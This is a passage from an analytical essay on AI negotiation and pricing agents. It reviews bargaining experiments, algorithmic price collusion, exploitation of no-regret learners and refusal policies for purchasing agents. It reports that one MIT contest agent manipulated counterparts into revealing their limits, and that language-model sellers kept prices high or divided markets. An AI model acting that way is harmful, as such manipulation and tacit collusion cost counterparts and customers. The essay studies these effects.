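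*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) had five models from 2025 bargain over the prices of second-hand and retail goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each side had a secret price limit, and they had up to ten rounds to agree. A worthwhile deal was possible in 10,000 of the 15,000 negotiations. The table covers those 10,000, and the shares in it are shares of the gain from completed deals.

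| Model | Deals as buyer | Share as buyer | Deals as seller | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

OpenAI's o3 came first in every column. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then came down faster than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended talks soonest. Despite its quick concessions, it got the fewest deals and the worst terms.

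Gemini 2.5 Pro shows more of a trade-off between deals and terms as a seller. It conceded more slowly than the other models and completed slightly fewer deals than any of them. It still gained much more overall than GPT-4.1, which completed 3 or 4 more deals per hundred but took 15 percentage points less of the gain from each.

o3 opens with a high price but soon lowers it, which is very different from refusing a deal. The Boulware programs in ANAC similarly hold out and then settle, and both strategies have the same weakness. A buyer that knew o3's habits could ignore the opening price and wait for a lower one, but none of the models in the tournament knew them.

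A counterpart that really won't concede is a harder test. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) had nine language-model variants and some simpler programs, including a rigid one called Tough, divide sets of items that each side valued differently. They treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game and looked for that game's equilibria. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025, best balanced total gains with fairness and were the least exploitable. Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

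For a principal, the result with Tough is more useful than the exploitability scores, because it shows what happens when somebody pushes.

### Can training teach a model to hold out?

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train better negotiators from two small versions of Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargaining with itself. In most conditions, this roughly doubled the share of the gain that the models captured, but they usually made fewer deals. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97 percent to 49 percent.

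The better terms did not make up for the lost deals. Before the training, this seller reached a deal in 97 percent of cases and took 39 percent of the gain, or about 38 percent of everything available. At a deal rate of 49 percent, it would have needed 78 percent of the gain from each deal to break even, and none of the trained sellers' reported shares was above 68 percent.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the models bargained with GPT-4.1 and received rewards based on the results. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99 percent, and its share fell back to 40 percent, almost exactly where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A profitable deal earned the model its share of the gain, but walking away and accepting a loss-making deal both earned nothing, so the model had no reason to refuse a bad deal. When the smaller model faced o3-mini and no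 worthwhile deal existed, it sold below its own limit in 6.5 percent of cases after this stage, up from 0.25 percent after the first.

They suggest penalising loss-making deals, which should stop a model from selling at a loss but wouldn't teach a purchasing agent to refuse an offer of 4, because that offer is profitable on its own. GPT-4.1 made its offers without knowing what the trainee had refused, so a refusal could never bring better offers in later negotiations. An agent that learns from one deal at a time against such an opponent will learn to accept 4, for the same reason that an agent deciding case by case accepts it.

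### Agents that almost never walk away

Language models lean towards agreement even without training in negotiation. In Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues' *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's top model at the time, traded about 92 percent of the time, usually near the midpoint between their price limits. In early trials the agents tended to compromise on those limits, so the researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the limits were absolute.

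Newer models agree even more often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate how much a buyer would order and pay. The buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. They reached a deal in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with each other.

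Language models don't always reach a high deal rate. In Erdogan and colleagues' markets, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 missed over a third of the possible gains when they knew everyone's exact values. But in Liang and Xu's setting, refusing deals hardly affected the terms. The next table shows how the leading models divided the gains.

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Share when buying from the other two | Share when selling to the other two |
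|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max's strong results as a buyer in the first column come from negotiating against itself, and it gives in very easily as a seller. Its advantage as a buyer mostly disappeared against other companies' models. A company that tests its agent only against copies of itself could easily overestimate how well the agent negotiates.

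The models lost surplus through delay instead. They took about three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and Liang and Xu calculate that the extra time destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. That estimate depends on how quickly they assumed a deal loses value. In some conditions, each additional round reduced a deal's value to one side by 60 percent. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, and software that exchanges offers within seconds should lose far less.

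Patience had the largest effect on the terms. When the leading models from different companies negotiated, buyers took 81 percent of the gain if they lost much less by waiting than the seller did, and 46 percent in the reverse case. Theory predicts 91 and 13 percent for self-interested bargainers, so the models stayed much closer to an even split. The prompts disclosed how patient both sides were, so these results don't show that a company would gain by secretly telling its agent to be patient.

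Models in the cheapest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, even though their instructions forbade it. The top models never did this against copies of themselves. Checking each contract's profit with ordinary software before signing would catch these mistakes.

### What stronger models take from weaker ones

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, in which up to ten agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models raised the total gains, but they also extracted more from weaker models. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it bargain.

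This combination can easily leave the weaker side worse off. Suppose two equally weak agents find a total gain of 8 and split it evenly. If a stronger counterpart finds a gain of 10 but takes 7, the weaker agent's principal gets 3 instead of 4. Differences in capability did less harm in the treaty game than in the other two, so the rules of the negotiation can limit the damage.

The most blatant case comes from Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations in which no worthwhile deal existed. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent of the time. o3 never sold below its limit to another copy of itself. The weaker sellers' principals would have been better off not negotiating.

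Other researchers have found similar gaps in price bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that advanced models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, but that the models kept distinct bargaining styles instead of converging on one rational strategy.

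*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four models with human negotiators and found that more capable models did not bargain better. People adapted to their circumstances, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range whether their position was strong or weak. Sellers from the GPT-4.1 family, for example, still opened at $235,000, the top of the range, when they had poor alternatives and little time. The models included small ones such as GPT-4.1-nano, which may be why the study found no improvement. But Liang and Xu found that a highly capable model, Qwen3-Max, could be the weakest seller, so capability is only a rough guide to who will get the better terms.

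### A market where people didn't notice their losses

Most of these experiments used imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used its employees' own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without asking anyone for approval. In the version of the market whose trades people actually carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

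Anthropic also ran three versions for comparison, bringing the total to four. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

Opus, the stronger model, got its users both more deals and better terms than Haiku did. Opus users completed about two more deals each. The median price was $12, and for the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. In one case, a user's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

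Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because those sellers had set higher asking prices before the market opened. Their items were no more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid no less. An experiment with such small sums could have missed a modest effect. The instructions also came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas the MIT entrants had days to refine their prompts. And telling an agent to negotiate hard doesn't tell it which offers to refuse.

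The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A principal who judges an agent by whether its deals look fair could miss this kind of loss. Anthropic detected it by running the same market several times with different models, which a company buying real supplies can't easily do.

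### Tricking an agent into showing its hand

One of the MIT entries that claimed the most value manipulated its counterparts into revealing their negotiating positions, then pressed them for the terms they had disclosed. It ranked in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left on them, which lowered its overall score. That impression would not have counted against it in a market that rewards only price.

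How much harm this does depends on the victim's rule for accepting offers. In the earlier example, a part costs a supplier $40 to make and is worth $60 to a buyer. If the buyer's agent accepts any price below $60, a supplier that discovers this limit will charge $59. But an agent that treats $50 as the fair price and follows the acceptance formula would accept $59 just under 53 percent of the time. The supplier would then average slightly less than the $10 it makes at the fair price, so it gains nothing by knowing the buyer's limit.

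The protection fails if the agent has been bluffing about its limit to get a better price than an even split, or if the counterpart can talk it out of its refusal schedule. If a stranger can persuade an agent to disclose a secret, they can probably persuade it to make an exception too, so it is safer to let ordinary code that doesn't read the counterpart's messages make the final decision to accept.

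### How people treat AI bargainers

Many suppliers will still be human. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points in March 2026, either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns proposing a split. Each refusal reduced what a deal was worth, and after three refusals both sides got nothing. In a third version, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay.

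| | Person against person | Person against AI | AI's earnings may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People accepting opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds ending with no deal | 8% | 2% | 0% |

People offered the AI less than they offered each other. They refused its unfair offers about as often as they refused a person's, but almost never did so in a third version, where the AI's earnings might go to another human. Participants in that version knew only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to infer that their choices could affect someone else. A company's purchasing agent resembles the AI in this version because its gains go to people. Human suppliers may therefore offer it less than they would offer a human buyer, but still be reluctant to refuse its low offers.

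GPT-5.4 sometimes refused low offers even when doing so earned it fewer points. When the AI's earnings benefited nobody, it turned down 17 percent of opening offers below 50. It then typically proposed 58 for the person and 42 for itself. After the delay, its 42 would be worth only about 17, less than the offer it had refused.

By the acceptance formula, the AI accepted too often to deter low offers. A person who offers it 38 keeps 62 if it accepts. If it refuses, the person can take the 58 it then proposes, which the delay has reduced to about 35. If an even split is fair, the AI can accept such offers at most 56 percent of the time without letting the person average more than 50. If it accepts them at its overall rate of 83 percent, the person averages 57. An even split is a standard that favors the AI here, because delay hurt the first proposer less and so gave the person the stronger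 position. Even so, people who offered the AI less than half probably gained by it.

### Has anyone let counterparts learn a refusal policy?

Refusing a bad offer should help an agent because later counterparts know about the refusal, so the most important test would give agents different refusal policies and let counterparts learn them. None of the experiments above does this. The MIT researchers list the lack of repeated encounters as a limitation of their competition. Their entrants revised their prompts after a preliminary round, so an entrant whose ruthless agent kept losing deals could soften it, but the agents themselves learned nothing from one negotiation to the next.

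The participants in Osaka had a slightly better chance to learn the AI's policy. Each person who faced the AI played ten rounds against the same model and made the opening offer in about five of them. But when the AI's earnings benefited nobody, it refused only 20 of the 130 opening offers, or less than one per person on average. That is far too few to learn from, and the researchers didn't compare a firmer AI with a softer one.

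In the 16-round markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated dealings didn't meaningfully restrain dishonest language-model sellers, because the language-model customers didn't punish dishonesty. This fits the theory that repetition achieves little if nobody refuses deals. But the study had no comparison group of customers who did punish dishonesty, so it can't show that punishment would have worked.

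Some newer tests let agents remember past deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs an online business for a simulated year and bargains repeatedly with the same suppliers. Each supplier has a secret minimum price that never changes, and the agent can use every past bargain to get closer to it. An honest supplier accepts anything above its minimum, so an agent that learns the minimum can take almost the whole gain from the trade. A few fraudulent suppliers pretend their minimum is higher, so the agent's best past price misleads it. But the suppliers follow programmed rules and only the agent learns, so the benchmark measures how well a model exploits a fixed policy.

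Two benchmarks from October 2026 have most of the features that a proper test would need. Agents in *TradeWar* (2026) keep a profile of each counterpart and revise their strategy after every episode, for example by turning to other partners when one fails to deliver. But they are reacting to broken promises, and refusing a low offer doesn't break a promise. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies groups of agents whose trust in each other carries over between negotiations. When the agents chose their own criteria for trust, they gave the most weight to consistency and compromise. An agent with a strict refusal schedule is consistent but doesn't compromise, so its counterparts might respect it or avoid it.

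A direct test could use four sets of buying agents. One would accept any offer, one would refuse every offer below 5, one would follow the acceptance formula and one would use a model's ordinary judgement. Suppliers would deal with each set hundreds of times and see the results of earlier offers, and the researchers would record whether the offers rose. Some suppliers would need to be limited to offers of 4 or less, because otherwise the test would leave out much of what the agents lose by refusing. The MIT organisers ran 120,000 negotiations with a small, cheap model, so the number of repetitions shouldn't be a problem.

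## What does algorithmic pricing show about punishment and exploitation?

Pricing software comes closer to that test than the negotiation experiments do. Online shops, airlines and petrol stations let programs set their prices, and because the same programs compete day after day, each can learn how the others respond. When one seller cuts its price and takes customers from its rivals, they can retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliating lowers their own profits too, but it may teach the first seller not to try again. A purchasing agent that refuses an offer of 4 is similarly giving up a gain now in the hope of better offers later.

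Competing sellers differ from the two sides of a deal, though. Much of the profit that sellers lose in a price war goes to their customers, but when an agent refuses a worthwhile deal, nobody gets the surplus it would have created.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Retaliation is straightforward when everyone can see who cut prices. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models the case where they can't. Several firms sell the same product and hold back output to keep the price up. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if another firm secretly sells more than its share or if demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time, then hold back output again.

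With a suitable trigger, cheating is unprofitable, so no firm cheats. Every price war therefore starts because demand is weak. The firms know this but fight anyway, because if they excused low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, a firm could sell more than its share and blame weak demand.

Green and Porter give an example in which a price war starts after 2.5 percent of normal weeks and lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

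*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a market in which the cost of such mistakes is easy to calculate. Two sellers produce at no cost, and the price averages 300 minus their total output. If they compete, each makes 100 units and earns 10,000 per period. If both limit output to 75 units, each earns 11,250. But a seller that secretly makes 112.5 units while the other makes 75 earns 12,656, or 1,406 more than it would by also making 75.

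If sellers could always detect cheating, the threat of two periods of competition would deter it, and they would never have to carry out the threat. Suppose instead that weak demand starts a price war after 10 percent of normal periods and cheating raises the chance to 50 percent. Cheating then adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of a war, so the war has to last longer to deter it. The table ignores discounting and assumes these chances stay the same in each row.

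| Each seller makes | Profit in a normal period | Gain from cheating once | War needed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11,250 | 1,406 | 4 periods | 10,893 |
| 82 | 11,152 | 729 | 2 periods | 10,960 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | none | 10,000 |

In the top row, the sellers spend over a quarter of their time in wars that nobody caused. They do better by making 82 units each, because cheating then gains them less and a shorter war deters it. Green and Porter cite a proof that firms in their model should likewise give up some profit in normal times to have fewer or shorter wars.

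A purchasing agent has the same difficulty when a supplier blames a poor offer on rising costs, since greedy suppliers can use that excuse too. The agent therefore has to refuse some honest suppliers, and these refusals don't prove its policy wrong. It could refuse less often if it claimed a slightly smaller share as fair.

The agent has some advantages over Green and Porter's firms. Those firms can punish only by competing with everybody, whereas the agent can refuse one supplier and keep buying from the rest. It can also ask for invoices to help it tell greed from bad luck, and the better it can do that, the fewer honest suppliers it needs to refuse.

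### Programs that learned to retaliate

Could software learn to do this without instructions? Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested a simple trial-and-error method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table that estimates, for every situation *s* and every price *a*, how much profit will follow from charging that price. Each time it charges a price and earns a profit π, it updates one entry:

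$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on future profit and s′ is the next situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks a price at random instead, but less often over time.

Two such programs competed repeatedly. Each chose from 15 prices and based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period, so it had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. Neither had any information about demand, and they couldn't communicate. Their profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the level of ordinary competition to that of a monopoly, depending on the settings.

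The programs might have kept prices high by deterring each other from undercutting, or they might just have failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. To find out which, the researchers waited until the programs' behavior had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 percent.

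The programs never learned to punish forever, unlike firms in many textbook models. Because the programs experiment, permanent punishment would have let one random price cut start an endless price war.

The profits also depended on the programs' ability to punish. Across the settings, programs that punished more harshly earned more, with a correlation of 0.76. Programs without memory, which can't retaliate, earned little more than competitive profits. Programs that gave much less weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95) reached only 16 percent. High prices were harder to sustain with more sellers, but three sellers still reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent.

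In the noisy market from the last table, Q-learning programs also learned to start price wars after weak demand. They reached 76 percent of the possible profit gain, compared with 80 percent when they had data on each other's output. With larger swings in demand, the figures were 72 and 84 percent. These programs stored only the last price, so they couldn't count how long a war had lasted. Instead, they punished large price drops more than small ones, and the punishment became milder as the price recovered, until it stopped. The acceptance formula similarly refuses very unfair offers more often than slightly unfair ones.

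### Were they really colluding?

The most detailed criticism, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), argues that these programs learn far too slowly to matter. With typical settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed their prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier.

The sellers also had to use the same program with the same settings and start at the same moment. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* says that this much coordination suggests the sellers would need an explicit agreement. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested earned more than Q-learning. A company that cared about profit would therefore have had a reason not to use Q-learning.

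One of Calvano and colleagues' own tests supports part of this criticism. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Most of what the programs had learned was specific to one partner, as with the separately trained bargaining agents that failed to cooperate in Stastny and colleagues' tests. The programs adapted to their new partners in less than a tenth of the original training time, but they ended up with slightly lower profits.

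Den Boer and colleagues also show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of price cut, response and recovery. In *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), the original researchers agree that some high prices are mistakes. They tested programs without memory, which can't punish, in a market where units cost 1 and a monopolist would charge 2. If the programs started with inflated estimates for every price, they settled on high prices anyway. If they started with neutral estimates and experimented at random, they charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory and enough patience, the programs that experimented at random earned over 80 percent of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

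I find this convincing evidence that some programs learn to deter each other, although it doesn't answer the objections about speed and identical software. It also doesn't explain why the programs in the 2020 experiment learned to punish price increases as well as cuts. A seller has no obvious reason to deter a rival from charging more, so perhaps the programs were partly punishing anything unfamiliar.

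Werner (2025) compared pricing programs with human sellers in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three, the programs weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave Q-learning programs information about demand from a common source. Programs that gave heavy weight to future profits kept their prices at the same high level whether demand was strong or weak.

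### German petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because companies rarely disclose what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, which could easily buy pricing software from 2017. It identifies likely users from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in many ways, so the paper also uses adoption decisions at company headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

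Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them adopted the software. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose 28 percent when both stations in a pair adopted it and did not change when only one did.

The results suggest that the software changed how stations competed. If it had only been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But the results don't show that threats between the programs raised prices, because other kinds of interaction can also do so.

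### Responding faster than the competition

One possibility is speed, which Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) studies. A seller that reprices faster than its rival is effectively committed to responding, because the rival knows the response will come before many customers have switched.

Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 10 units minus twice its own price plus 1.5 times the other's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other responds within minutes. The fast shop will quickly follow any price cut, so a cut wins the slow shop fewer customers. The slow shop does best by raising its price to 4.78, and the fast shop then charges 4.29. The slow shop earns 32.9 and the fast one 36.9.

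Neither shop is punishing the other. The fast shop always charges whatever is most profitable given the other's price, so its response is believable without any sacrifice. A purchasing agent does have to make a sacrifice, because refusing an offer of 4 always means losing 4.

### Language models that fear price wars

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy could see the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and it wrote plans to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

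The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated the emphasis on profit, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. An updated version of the study reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

The high prices were partly the result of plans to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence warning against price wars. The model then charged substantially more. The models also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over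 several periods.

This is evidence that language models respond to expected retaliation. They almost never walk away when bargaining, but as sellers they avoid undercutting a rival that might retaliate. A supplier's model might therefore raise its offers to a purchasing agent known to refuse low ones, though nobody has shown this yet. The same caution could also be a weakness. If a few words about price wars can change a model's prices, a competitor's empty threats may be enough to deter it from cutting them.

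Language-model agents can also avoid competing with each other by dividing up the market, as agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

### How a learning buyer can lose everything

A program that learns from experience can also end up giving the other side the whole surplus. Many learning methods guarantee "no regret", meaning that in the long run the program does about as well on average as if it had followed the best single fixed rule from the start. Standard methods do this by favouring whatever would have earned the most in total so far, and *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) shows how a seller can exploit this.

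In a simple version, a buyer's program bids for one item a day for 600 days. The item is worth 10 to the buyer on half the days and 5 on the others, and it costs the seller nothing. The seller doesn't know which kind of day it is. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 5 a day on average, or 3,000 in total. If the seller charges 5, the buyer gains 1,500.

But suppose the program has to bid before it knows what winning will cost. For each kind of day, it bids as long as bidding has been profitable overall. The seller gives the item away for the first 300 days, then charges 20:

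| Days | Cost of winning | Program's total from days worth 5 | Program's total from days worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 0 | rises to 750 | rises to 1,500 |
| 301–400 | 20 | falls to 0 | falls to 1,000 |
| 401–600 | 20 | stays at 0, since it stops bidding | falls to 0 |

The seller collects 4,000 and the buyer gains nothing. The program's guarantee still holds, because no fixed rule would have done better. Never bidding would also have earned zero, and bidding every day would have lost money.

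*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that a more elaborate scheme can take almost the full value of the items, 4,500 in this example. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several learning buyers. The vulnerable methods include two standard ones, Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader.

A stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, prevents the trick. It requires the program to check, for each rule it followed, whether another rule would have done better on the same occasions. From day 401 the program's rule was to bid only when the item was worth 10, and it lost 1,000 that it would have kept by not bidding at all. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that when both sides' payoffs are known, a player facing a learner with no swap regret can't earn more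 in the long run than it could by committing to one strategy in advance. The corresponding limit for the seller in this example is 3,000.

An agent that sees the price before buying can avoid this trick by refusing to pay 20 for something worth 10. The danger is greater when the agent learns the cost only later, as in some advertising auctions, or can't judge a shipment until it has used the goods.

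More importantly, neither guarantee stops an agent from being exploited in the way that matters to its principal. An agent that accepts an offer of 1 out of 10 a thousand times has no regret of either kind, because both calculations hold the offers fixed and leave out the better ones that refusing might have brought.

### High prices without threats

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can approach the monopoly level even if one seller uses a learning method with no swap regret and the other ignores everything its rival does, and so can't punish the rival for cutting prices.

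A small example shows how this can happen. Two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices, and one customer, who will pay up to 10, buys from the cheaper seller. If they undercut each other as usual, the price falls to 1. Suppose the first seller instead tosses a coin each day to choose between 5 and 10, whatever the second seller charges. The second seller earns 4 if it charges 4 and always makes the sale, but averages 4.5 if it charges 9 and makes the sale half the time, so it will learn to charge 9. The first seller then averages 2.5, and the customer pays an average of 7.

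Neither seller has any reason to fear retaliation, but both earn far more than they would by competing. High prices alone, at petrol stations or anywhere else, therefore don't show that punishment works. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion.

A regulator could still detect a problem by checking the sellers' data for missed opportunities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that two sellers can both have no regret in the ordinary sense and still charge high prices, but they can't both do so and pass a stricter test. This test checks, for each price a seller charged, whether another price would have earned more on those occasions. In the example, the first seller fails because it sells nothing whenever it charges 10, when it could have charged 8 and made the sale.

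### Who pays for the discipline?

A price war hurts sellers but helps their customers, so sellers that deter each other from cutting prices gain at their customers' expense. In the market where price averages 300 minus total output, two competing sellers charge 100 and sell 200 units in total. If both restrict output, they charge 150 and sell 150. Their combined profit rises by 2,500, but their customers lose 8,750, so society is 6,250 worse off.

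A purchasing agent creates waste by refusing deals. If its refusals lead suppliers to offer 5 instead of 4, the principal gains only what the suppliers lose. A refusal that only improves the principal's share is therefore a net loss to society, even if it is sensible for the principal. A refusal may also benefit society by preventing later bargaining failures, but the principal's profits don't measure that benefit.

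Harm to outsiders is more likely if many buyers act together. If competing manufacturers all use one vendor's agent, and it refuses the same offers for all of them, suppliers can't escape a harsh schedule by selling to a different manufacturer. If the schedule holds prices down far enough, some suppliers may produce less or leave the market, which would hurt other customers as well as the suppliers.

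### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current legal theory allows tacit collusion, in which sellers reach the same high prices without an explicit agreement. Programs that separately learn to keep prices high may therefore be legal, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. The law still applies to companies that use software to carry out an actual cartel agreement.

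A company can't use ignorance of its own software as a defense, though. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Investigators can also run a pricing program in a simulated market to see how it responds to a price cut, which they can't do with a human manager.

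Making a refusal policy public, as is usually advised, may also carry legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as a way of communicating with competitors. That advice is for sellers, but a buyer who publishes a refusal schedule for its suppliers also shows it to rival buyers. A company would be safer explaining its policy privately to each supplier, though suppliers would then find it harder to check that they are all treated the same.

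## How should a principal set the refusal rate?

The best policy depends mainly on how many suppliers will change their offers in response. A simple illustrative model extends the earlier example, in which the agent regards 5 out of 10 as fair. A share *s* of suppliers are responsive and make whatever offer earns them the most, while the rest always offer 4.

An agent that accepts only offers of 4 or more still earns 4, and one that refuses anything below 5 still averages 5*s*. If the agent accepts everything, responsive suppliers offer almost nothing and it averages 4(1 − *s*). If it follows the acceptance formula and accepts offers of 4 just under 5/6 of the time, it averages 5*s* + 3.33(1 − *s*).

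| Policy | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 3.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Accept 4 or more | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Refuse anything below 5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Accept 4 just under 5/6 of the time | 3.67 | 4.17 | 4.83 |

Accepting only offers of 4 or more is at least as good as accepting everything, so the formula should be compared with that rule. The formula beats it only when *s* exceeds 0.4, though it beats accepting everything once *s* exceeds about 0.12. Below 0.4, the agent should accept an offer of 4 and refuse only worse offers.

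The 0.4 isn't a coincidence. Suppose the fixed suppliers offer *y* out of a surplus *S*, and the agent raises its claim slightly above *y*, by Δ. It gains Δ from each responsive supplier. To keep low offers unprofitable, it must refuse a further Δ/(*S* − *y*) of the offers from everyone else, and each refusal costs it *y*. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$s\,\Delta=(1-s)\,\frac{\Delta}{S-y}\,y, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\frac{y}{S}$$

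So the break-even share of responsive suppliers equals the share of the surplus that unresponsive suppliers offer. If they offer 1 out of 10, the formula is worth using when more than one supplier in ten is responsive.

The equation no longer includes the fair point, so if claiming 5 earns the agent more than claiming 4, claiming 9 earns it even more. With half the suppliers responsive, the agent would average 4.83 by claiming 9, compared with 4.17 by claiming 5. This happens because the model's responsive suppliers have no fair point of their own and accept any claim. Real suppliers may refuse too, and two sides that both claim 9 lose almost everything. The principal needs another reason for choosing 5, and can then use the model to decide whether defending it is worthwhile.

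### Choose a schedule, not a rate

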